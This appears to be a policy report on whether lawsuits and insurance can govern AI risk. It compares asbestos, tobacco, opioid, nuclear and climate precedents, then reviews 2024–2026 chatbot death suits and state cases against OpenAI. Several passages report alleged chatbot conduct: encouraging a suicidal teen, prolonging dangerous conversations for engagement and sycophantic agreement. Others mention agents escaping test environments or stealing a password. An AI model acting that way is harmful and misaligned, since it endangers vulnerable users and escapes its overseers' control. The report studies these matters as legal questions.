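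Insurers faced similar problems with computer security. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price instead of making customers improve their security. Insurers also routinely paid ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS argues that independent inspectors and a national database of AI incidents could prevent the same problems in AI insurance, but even good inspectors could not estimate the odds of a harm that no one has imagined.

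Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' prices would also reflect how dangerous investors thought a developer was. But an AI disaster would be hard to specify in advance, and a bond cannot compensate anyone if financial markets stop working.

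### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and promised government money above the private insurance. Later amendments moved most of that cost to the industry. The operator of each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. The companies owe nothing beyond that, but Congress has promised to consider further help for the victims. The Supreme Court upheld the liability limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

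The American system has never had to deal with a disaster on the largest scale. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, several times the size of the whole American fund.

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. A shared fund would make each developer pay for its rivals' accidents, so each would have a reason to monitor the others. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants. But there are only a few frontier developers to share the cost, and five of them would each have to pledge $10 billion to create a $50 billion fund. A developer that caused a catastrophe would still pay only part of its cost.

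CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would suit AI. Reactors are in known places under one federal regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of systems across the economy. This objection is strongest when a defect causes losses at thousands of companies, and weaker when a model escapes from its developer's own servers, because investigators would at least know which company to investigate.

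Price-Anderson's liability limit also takes away some of operators' reason to be careful. Weil points out that nuclear liability was never mainly meant to change operators' behavior, because American regulators already control the plants closely. Copying the limit for AI without similarly close regulation would protect developers from large claims while doing little to reduce the risk.

### When nobody is left to sue

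If a catastrophe bankrupts the developer but leaves the courts working, the victims can divide what remains, as asbestos victims did when manufacturers went bankrupt. If it kills everyone, nobody can bring a claim. Weil notes that the damages for a quick and painless extinction would also be calculated as zero. In almost every state, a dead person's estate gets no compensation for the loss of life itself. The estate can recover costs such as medical bills and lost wages from before the death, and surviving relatives can sue for what they have lost, but such an extinction would leave no bills and no relatives. Weil doubts that a court would use zero when calculating punitive damages for an earlier accident, but he wants legislatures to change the law so that damages include the value of a person's life to that person.

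The threat of a lawsuit after extinction cannot deter anyone. A court can still influence the developer beforehand, by granting an injunction or by awarding damages for a smaller accident. If the law requires insurance, an insurer can also block a release by refusing to cover it. The developer's managers would die too, but that won't stop them if they wrongly believe their model is safe. Weil told AXRP that, without an outright ban on some systems, "policy is not going to solve that particular scenario." This seems too pessimistic, because a compulsory outside test might reveal the mistake before release.

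## What happened when courts faced earlier mass harms?

No court has faced an AI catastrophe, so the best evidence of how courts might cope with one comes from other products. Asbestos and opioids have each killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and cigarettes have killed millions. In all three cases, companies knew of the danger well before any court made them pay for the harm.

| | Asbestos | Tobacco | Opioids |
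|---|---|---|---|
| Danger known inside the industry | By the 1930s | By 1953 | By the late 1990s, according to federal prosecutors |
| First suits | 1960s | 1954 | About 2001 |
| First major win | 1973, *Borel v. Fibreboard* | 1996, first verdict that a company ended up paying; 1998, settlement with 46 states | 2007, guilty plea by a Purdue affiliate; 2022, first nationwide settlement |
| Money | $70 billion spent through 2002 | About $246 billion promised to states over 25 years | More than $50 billion promised, mostly to governments |
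| Share reaching victims | 42 percent | None directly from the state settlements | Small; about 11 percent of Purdue's settlement |
| Bankruptcies | About 100 companies by 2011 | None of the four largest companies | Purdue, Insys, Mallinckrodt, Endo |
| What reduced the harm | Workplace rules, substitutes, fear of liability | Taxes, smoke-free laws, education, higher prices after the settlement | Fewer prescriptions, though illegal drugs then drove deaths higher |

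The sums are not strictly comparable. The asbestos figure is money that companies and insurers had already spent, including on lawyers, while the other two are mostly promises to pay over many years.

### Decades between the warning and the first win

Doctors recognized asbestos as a cause of lung disease as early as 1900, according to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), an audit for Congress. According to RAND, evidence in the first successful lawsuits showed that several major manufacturers knew of the danger by the 1930s and hid it from their employees. But workers didn't start suing until the 1960s. Their first big victory came in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had died before his trial.

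Much of the delay came from the disease, which usually appears 20 to 40 years after exposure to asbestos, so workers had to connect their cancer to a job they had held decades earlier. Each claim also needed expensive scientific evidence, and few lawyers would risk their own money suing large corporations.

Smokers had a different problem. Juries tended to blame them for smoking, and the cigarette companies outspent them. People had already been suing the companies for ten years when the Surgeon General published the first official report on smoking and health in 1964. HHS, the US health department, writes that it took another 30 years for the lawsuits to have a deep impact on tobacco control. Rose Cipollone sued in 1983 and died the next year. A jury awarded her family $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. *Tobacco* reports that by then her lawyers had spent more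 than $6.2 million, against the companies' $40 million, and could not afford a second trial. The first smoker to collect a jury award was Grady Carter, who sued in 1991, won $750,000 in 1996 and received it in 2001, 47 years after the first suit.

The documents from Cipollone's case mattered more than its verdict. The judge made the industry release thousands of pages of internal papers, and later plaintiffs obtained millions more. In a 1963 memo, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, the company Carter later sued, described nicotine as an addictive drug. That memo became public in the 1990s after a paralegal working on the company's legal defense copied it and thousands of other pages. The companies had been telling the public that nobody had proved smoking was addictive or caused cancer.

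State governments then got around the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing over their own spending. Beginning with Mississippi in 1994, they sought to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. AI developers will often blame users too, as Harlan Freight's developer would blame the company for handing over its password, but it is harder to blame a state that sues over the cost to the public.

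Opioid litigation moved faster. Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it aggressively while playing down the risk of addiction. Ballotpedia's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* notes that even the label approved by the Food and Drug Administration presented the risk as low. West Virginia sued in 2001 and settled for $10 million in 2004. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal felony in 2007. In 2022, three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson completed a $26 billion settlement with states and local governments.

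The opioid litigation moved faster partly because the states had learned from tobacco to hire outside lawyers, share documents and negotiate together. But the wait still lasted two decades, and annual opioid overdose deaths rose from about 8,000 in 1999 to 80,000 in 2021.

### The same nuisance claim, with different results

Most opioid settlements came before courts agreed on whether the companies had broken the law. Governments argued that flooding a community with opioids was a public nuisance. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge agreed and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The state's highest court reversed the ruling in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Johnson & Johnson completed the nationwide settlement three months later anyway.

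Other courts also disagreed. In the summer of 2022, a federal judge found that Walgreens had contributed to a nuisance in San Francisco, and the company later settled for about $230 million. That same summer, another federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two Ohio counties $650 million. Ohio's highest court undermined that award in December 2024 by ruling that a state product liability law barred the claims. A West Virginia community lost to three distributors at trial in 2022, but a federal appeals court revived its case in October 2025. A Baltimore jury awarded the city $266 million in 2024, and the judge cut this to about $52 million the following year.

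These rulings matter for California's case against OpenAI, which also relies on public nuisance. In California, lead paint companies lost a public nuisance case in 2017, but a judge rejected the theory against opioid manufacturers in 2021. With precedents on both sides, an AI developer might well prefer to settle, which would leave open whether the theory applies to AI.

### Where the money went

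Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, traced the $70 billion that American companies and insurers spent on asbestos claims through 2002. By then, about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 defendants. Claimants received 42 cents of every dollar spent, or roughly $29 billion. Another 31 cents went to defense costs, and 27 cents went to the claimants' lawyers and other expenses.

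About 90 percent of new claims came from people with noncancerous injuries, and there was some evidence that most of them could still carry on their daily lives. Some defendants found it cheaper to pay a few hundred dollars on almost every claim than to investigate each one. These payments gave many people some compensation but used up money that later cancer patients would need.

It also weakened deterrence. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with a looser connection to asbestos, including textile, paper, glass and food businesses. Carroll and colleagues point out that executives have no reason to change their behavior if they think their behavior has little effect on whether they will have to pay. The same could happen after a large AI accident if the developer went bankrupt and victims sued every company that had used its model.

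The tobacco settlements divided the money differently. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The American Lung Association puts its value at $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing indefinitely. The American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* uses a figure of $246 billion, which also includes about $40 billion from earlier settlements with Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas.

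None of this money went directly to people with smoking-related diseases. The agreement did not tell states how to spend it, and many used it to fill gaps in their budgets. In fiscal year 2016, states collected $25.8 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes but spent 1.8 percent of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to a report quoted in the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement*. The companies passed much of their cost on to smokers by raising prices, beginning with 45 cents a pack in the month of the settlement.

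The opioid negotiators tried to avoid repeating that mistake. The $26 billion agreement requires governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis. But people who became addicted, and the families of those who died, received little of it directly.

### When the company goes bankrupt

Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 while still profitable because it wanted protection from claims it expected to face for decades. It emerged in 1988 after agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion into a trust for victims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the trust's funding included $615 million from insurers, 24 million new shares in the company, annual payments of $75 million for 24 years, and up to a fifth of the company's net earnings.

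The trust began by paying claims in full and soon ran short of money. RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* records that it later cut payments to 5 percent of each claim's assigned value, then raised them to 7.5 percent in 2008. That year the trust valued a typical claim for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, at $350,000, so the patient would receive $26,250. Early claimants were paid in full because they came forward before anyone knew how many claims there would be, not because they had suffered more than later ones.

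By 2011 about 100 companies had followed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos, and 60 trusts held nearly $37 billion for victims. The trusts are cheaper to run than lawsuits. In 2008 the largest ones spent about 95 percent of their outlays on claims. Even if lawyers took a quarter of that, claimants would have kept about 71 percent of the total, though this leaves out the legal costs of setting up the trusts. Many of the trusts were badly underfunded, and RAND found that the median trust paid 25 percent of a claim's value.

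Purdue's bankruptcy raised a different problem, because the company's owners had already taken much of its money. In the years before Purdue filed in 2019, members of the Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion. This reduced the company's total assets by 75 percent, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2024). The Sacklers then offered about $4.3 billion, and later as much as $6 billion, if the bankruptcy court would protect them from all opioid lawsuits, including those of victims who had not agreed to the deal.

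In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel victims' claims against people who have not gone bankrupt themselves unless those victims consent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the ruling would deprive victims of compensation they had been promised. But the Sacklers and Purdue came back with a larger offer of about $7.4 billion, which a judge approved in November 2025. The new deal protects the Sacklers only from people who agreed to release them and reserves roughly $850 million for individual victims.

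Restructuring GlobalView's *In Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court Fires a Canon of Construction* (2024) notes that the ruling does not apply to asbestos. In 1994 Congress passed a special law that lets a bankrupt asbestos company send all present and future claims to a trust. No such law exists for AI, so if a frontier developer went bankrupt after a mass accident, its investors could not buy complete protection from lawsuits without the victims' agreement. That gives victims more bargaining power, but only if the investors still have money that a court can reach.

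Even a court-approved settlement may not be paid in full. The opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt promised $1.7 billion in its first bankruptcy, then went bankrupt again in 2023 and avoided paying $1 billion of it.

### Did the lawsuits reduce the harm?

American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of Borel's victory. Congress had passed a workplace safety law in 1970, and federal limits on asbestos dust followed soon afterwards. Regulation, publicity and the first lawsuits all arrived within a few years of one another, so the later decline is hard to credit to the court alone.

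The 1990s give a better idea of what liability did by itself. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products. Two years later the same federal appeals court that had ruled for Borel threw out most of the ban, finding that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome rules. Asbestos remained legal in many products, but manufacturers did not go back to it, and use continued to fall. The EPA did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Fear of lawsuits was probably one of the main reasons American companies avoided a product they could legally sell.

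Liability came too late for most of the people asbestos had already harmed. A 1982 study by William Nicholson and colleagues, which RAND reproduces, projected 312,380 deaths from asbestos-related cancers between 1965 and 2004, and another 120,085 by 2029, from exposure before 1980. Other researchers predicted far fewer deaths. But when RAND checked the mesothelioma projections against later cancer records, they were fairly close.

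The 1998 tobacco settlement restricted advertising and banned cartoon characters and most billboards. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids found that the companies' annual spending on cigarette marketing almost doubled, from $6.9 billion in 1998 to $13.4 billion in 2005. Much of the increase went on discounts, which offset part of the rise in prices.

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and 24 percent in 1998, the year of the settlement. By 2017 the figure was 14 percent, according to *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)* (Myers, 2018). The rate fell by about half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, but as a share of remaining smokers, the decline accelerated from about 1.7 percent a year to 2.8 percent. Myers, who led the campaign group, credits the settlement with an important role alongside higher taxes and smoke-free laws.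 This seems fair, though a legislature could have produced the settlement's price rise with a tax.

A federal case against the tobacco companies shows how hard it can be to get even a modest order about future conduct. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. An appeals court had already ruled that the statute allowed her to prevent future violations but not take away past profits. She ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. After years of appeals over the wording, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

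The harm from opioids changed as people responded to it. Doctors wrote fewer opioid prescriptions after 2012, and most of the decline came before the largest settlements. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that after Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject in 2010, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Illegal fentanyl later killed many more people. Overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024. Settlement money may have helped by paying for treatment and overdose-reversal drugs, but researchers disagree about the causes.

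### Asking courts to act on the climate

Plaintiffs in the asbestos, tobacco and opioid cases mostly asked for money after someone had been hurt. Climate litigation is closer to a suit over future AI risk, because plaintiffs often ask a court to prevent harm that will fall on many people over many years.

The best-known success is *Urgenda v. Netherlands*. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government in 2013 together with almost 900 citizens. In 2015 a court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, but let it decide how. Existing policies were expected to achieve a cut of 14 to 17 percent. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, reasoning that the European Convention on Human Rights required the state to protect its residents from a serious risk, even one that would develop over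 decades.

In *KlimaSeniors v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in heat waves. It found that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life by missing past emissions targets and failing to set a proper limit on future emissions. The court rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. It also did not order Switzerland to cut emissions by any particular amount. Both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, but the European committee that supervises such judgments continued to press Switzerland to do more.

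American judges were more reluctant. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people asked the courts to order the federal government to plan an end to fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that federal policy had contributed, but it dismissed the case by two votes to one because it thought courts lacked the power to design and supervise such a plan. The Supreme Court declined to hear their final appeal in March 2025. Young plaintiffs in Montana made a smaller request in state court and won. In December 2024 the state's highest court struck down a law that had stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews.

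Courts have also been cautious about ordering companies to act. A Dutch court told Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45 percent, but an appeals court removed the figure in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change but found no scientific basis for applying a specific percentage to one company.

A German case decided in May 2025 is the closest to a suit over AI risk. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a lake that could flood his town as a glacier melts. He asked the energy company RWE to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of flood defenses, matching the company's estimated share of industrial emissions since the 19th century. After almost ten years, the court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for the cost of preventing such harm. But Luciano Lliuya lost because experts put the chance of floodwater reaching his house at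 only about 1 percent over 30 years. The judges did not have to consider a 1 percent chance of killing millions of people, which would deserve a different answer.

There is little evidence that these cases reduced emissions. The best example is the Netherlands, where the government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam five years early and put limits on others. In 2019, Dutch emissions were still about 18 percent below the 1990 level. The country met the 25 percent target in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, a mild winter and cheap natural gas, and emissions rose slightly the next year. The court order clearly changed Dutch policy, but it probably reduced emissions much less than the 2020 figures suggest.

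Courts are still issuing such orders. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to adopt binding emissions targets. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice had advised, in a non-binding opinion, that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant climate harm.

### What carries over to AI

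By the time Dutch judges decided *Urgenda*, scientists had spent decades measuring greenhouse gases, governments had agreed on a range of targets, and the Netherlands itself had once planned to cut emissions by 30 percent. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI risk that a judge could use. The nearest substitute may be a developer's own published safety plan, since a judge could order the company to follow it without inventing a standard. *Juliana* suggests that a request to freeze or redesign a whole industry is much less likely to succeed.

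Some features of AI should make litigation work better than it did for asbestos. Harlan Freight discovers its loss within hours rather than after 30 years, and the developer's logs may record exactly what its agent did. Internal documents could also matter as much as they did in the tobacco lawsuits.

Other features of AI make it harder to govern through lawsuits. Asbestos fibers caused the same diseases in 1940 and 1970, so what lawyers learned in one case helped them in thousands of others. AI models change too fast for that. Findings about a company's conduct, such as releasing models without proper tests, will still stay useful for longer than findings about how one model behaved. And if courts make one company's model safer, some users may switch to a more dangerous one, much as some people moved from OxyContin to heroin.

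Paying victims from a company's future profits can also give the recipients a reason to protect the company. The Johns-Manville trust owned shares in the company, and the states' tobacco payments depend on how many cigarettes people buy. In 2003, when a large verdict in Illinois threatened Philip Morris with bankruptcy, many state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond the company had to post to appeal, because they feared losing their payments. A state that depended on an AI developer's revenue might hesitate to ask a court to block the developer's next model.

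The largest difference between earlier mass harms and a possible AI accident is time. Asbestos, tobacco and opioids harmed people one at a time over decades, so courts could make mistakes, watch what happened and try something else while most of the country was unaffected. Even so, by Nicholson's figures, asbestos caused more than 40,000 cancer deaths between 1965 and Borel's victory in 1973. If an AI accident killed that many people in a week, the first ruling on liability would come after all the deaths instead of partway through.

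A long series of smaller AI incidents could give courts the practice they had with asbestos, but only if the incidents harm people who can sue, involve the same weaknesses that could lead to a catastrophe, and lead to court results before something much worse happens. Escapes from test environments are a good candidate because they have happened repeatedly, states are already suing over them, and poor containment is dangerous whether an agent steals a password or does something far more destructive. Models that help terrorists make pathogens may not provide such a series, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

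## What have lawsuits over AI harms achieved so far?

The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to an AI chatbot was filed in October 2024, so courts have been handling such cases for about two years. Judges have let several of them go forward, one chatbot company has settled with a group of families, and teenagers now get more protection than they did in 2024. But KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) described families who were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

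### The first ruling on a chatbot death

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His chatbot was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he allegedly fell in love with it. He killed himself in February 2024, seconds after the chatbot told him to "come home", according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

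In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157 (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a remedy. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and let the rest proceed.

She ruled that the app is a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She thought the negligence claim could rest on the companies having created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, a risk they could control. She also let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the product, because it allegedly helped build the underlying model into the app and supplied the computing. That argument could matter to Harlan Freight, whose agent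 came from a small firm but ran on a frontier developer's model.

The companies' main defense was that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway answered that she was not prepared to call those words speech "at this stage". Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this is plainly wrong, since speech means stringing words together. He also thinks nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses, and that a missing age check can't be a defect because the government may not require one. That last objection became weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though that decision may not extend to ordinary conversation.

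No higher court will resolve these disagreements in Garcia's case. The parties settled in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four similar suits (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Conway's opinion does not bind other judges, but lawyers often cite it. Chambers' guide for practitioners, *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), treats it as rejecting the idea that software can never be a product.

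### The deaths linked to ChatGPT

OpenAI faces many more cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, claiming under both strict products liability and negligence that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI had failed to warn of the danger. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company cared more about keeping him engaged (summarized in Fortune, 2025).

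OpenAI replied in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its main arguments, that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The company also blamed his misuse of the service, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. A jury could easily hold the 100 referrals against OpenAI. They suggest that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly registered danger and continued the conversation.

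Raine's history matters because his parents must prove causation. Under California law, they must persuade a jury that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims in these cases will depend on this question. Causation may be easier to prove in a newer suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who killed himself after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause.

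In February 2026 a California judge ordered that one court handle *Raine* together with many similar suits, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July the group had grown to about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the total could soon reach 50 or more, and the litigation was expected to last for years (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

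### When the user hurts somebody else

Some plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. Seven suits in San Francisco over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). More suits, filed in September, allege that officials responsible for public relations overruled a recommendation from OpenAI's safety team to report her. OpenAI disputes this account of its decision (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

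People normally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps if a patient threatens an identifiable person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and it may have no way to tell who the victim will be. But unlike a gun maker, it has systems that can detect a plan of attack in a customer's words.

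These cases could matter for much larger harms. If OpenAI had a duty to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, it would be hard to argue that it had no duty to report a user who wanted help with a pathogen. But such a duty might discourage companies from monitoring conversations, much as fear of lawsuits may discourage them from testing their models.

At least one judge has issued an order to prevent an AI harm before it happened. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he would use it to plan violence against her. Her lawyer said the order took less than one business day. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that OpenAI had to hand over his chat logs. Courts grant this kind of preventive order most readily. It concerned one account, which OpenAI had suspended the day before she sued, and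 one person who said she was in immediate danger.

### The verdicts against social media companies

Two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 are the best guide to how a jury might react to chatbots. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed endless feeds, automatic playback and other features for addicting her and worsening her depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, as the Associated Press reports in *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and had failed to warn her. It awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility. The verdict did not require either company to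 change its app.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had found that Meta violated New Mexico's consumer protection law thousands of times, and set civil penalties of $375 million. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of exposing children to sexual predators. The state's separate public nuisance claim, which could lead to orders about the platforms' design, went to the judge. Meta and Google said they would appeal the verdicts against them.

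K.G.M.'s award is tiny for companies of that size. But the federal courts alone have thousands of similar claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), and a thousand awards of $6 million would total $6 billion. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports an $18 billion agreement by Meta over children's safety.

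Social media plaintiffs attack the design of the apps largely because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers went through the apps feature by feature. Her *Order granting and denying in part* allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks but not about endless feeds, which she thought Section 230 protects. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who supervises the California state cases, ruled that social media platforms are not products, but she let users sue for negligence. The K.G.M. verdict therefore rests on negligence and leaves open whether chatbot plaintiffs can rely on strict liability.

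Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for lawsuits over chatbots. It covers information somebody else provides, whereas ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. A company could argue that the model only rearranges what users and websites supply, but that looks weak when the chatbot has written a new message to one child.

The First Amendment is a bigger problem for chatbot plaintiffs than for K.G.M. A jury can fault automatic playback without considering what the next video is about. A chatbot usually does its damage through words, so a claim about bad design may really be a complaint about speech. Claims about a missing age check, or a failure to end a conversation after repeated signs of danger, survive this objection better because they look like claims about design. A model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to classify, because its developer trained it to behave that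 way but the tendency shows only in what it writes.

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots should have better evidence of causation than those suing over social media, at least if their conversations were saved. Raine's jury will be able to read what ChatGPT told him, whereas K.G.M.'s jury had to separate the effect of years of scrolling from everything else in her life.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

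New Mexico's approach is easier to apply to chatbots than K.G.M.'s. A state that claims deception has to prove that a company misled consumers about its product, but it generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The First Amendment also gives little protection to false advertising.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its suit, based on product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices law, accuses the company of ignoring safety warnings and selling a product it knew was harmful. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and, among other changes, a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Its attorney general spoke of penalties of "potentially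 up to billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also criticize the company's age ratings and its collection of children's data.

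OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that this group of attorneys general is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, and that all of its members except Arizona's are Republicans. Nine separate state cases are still a serious threat, because OpenAI has to win all of them to avoid paying, and one state's loss would not stop the others.

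The states want remedies that go beyond the injuries they describe. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists changes to how ChatGPT works, stronger protections for users, penalties and damages. The states also want to restrict self-improving models. That request has little to do with a teenager who received bad advice, so it will need its own evidence.

### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

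No court ordered the main safety changes that chatbot companies made between 2024 and 2026. The table lists those changes alongside the lawsuits and other pressures of the time.

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Safety change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | National press coverage | Character.AI announces crisis messages and tighter limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Press coverage | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
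| April 2025 | None yet against OpenAI over a death | Complaints from users | OpenAI withdraws an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT |
| August–September 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, Senate hearing | OpenAI promises better crisis responses, then launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | More suits against both companies | California law on companion chatbots, bill in Congress | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 |
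| February 2026 | No suit yet over Tumbler Ridge | Canadian ministers summon OpenAI | OpenAI says it will report more dangerous users to the police |
| March 2026 | California has just coordinated the ChatGPT suits | Continuing press coverage | OpenAI announces a "trusted contact" feature |
| August 2026 | Florida's suit is pending | Meta's settlement with the states | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

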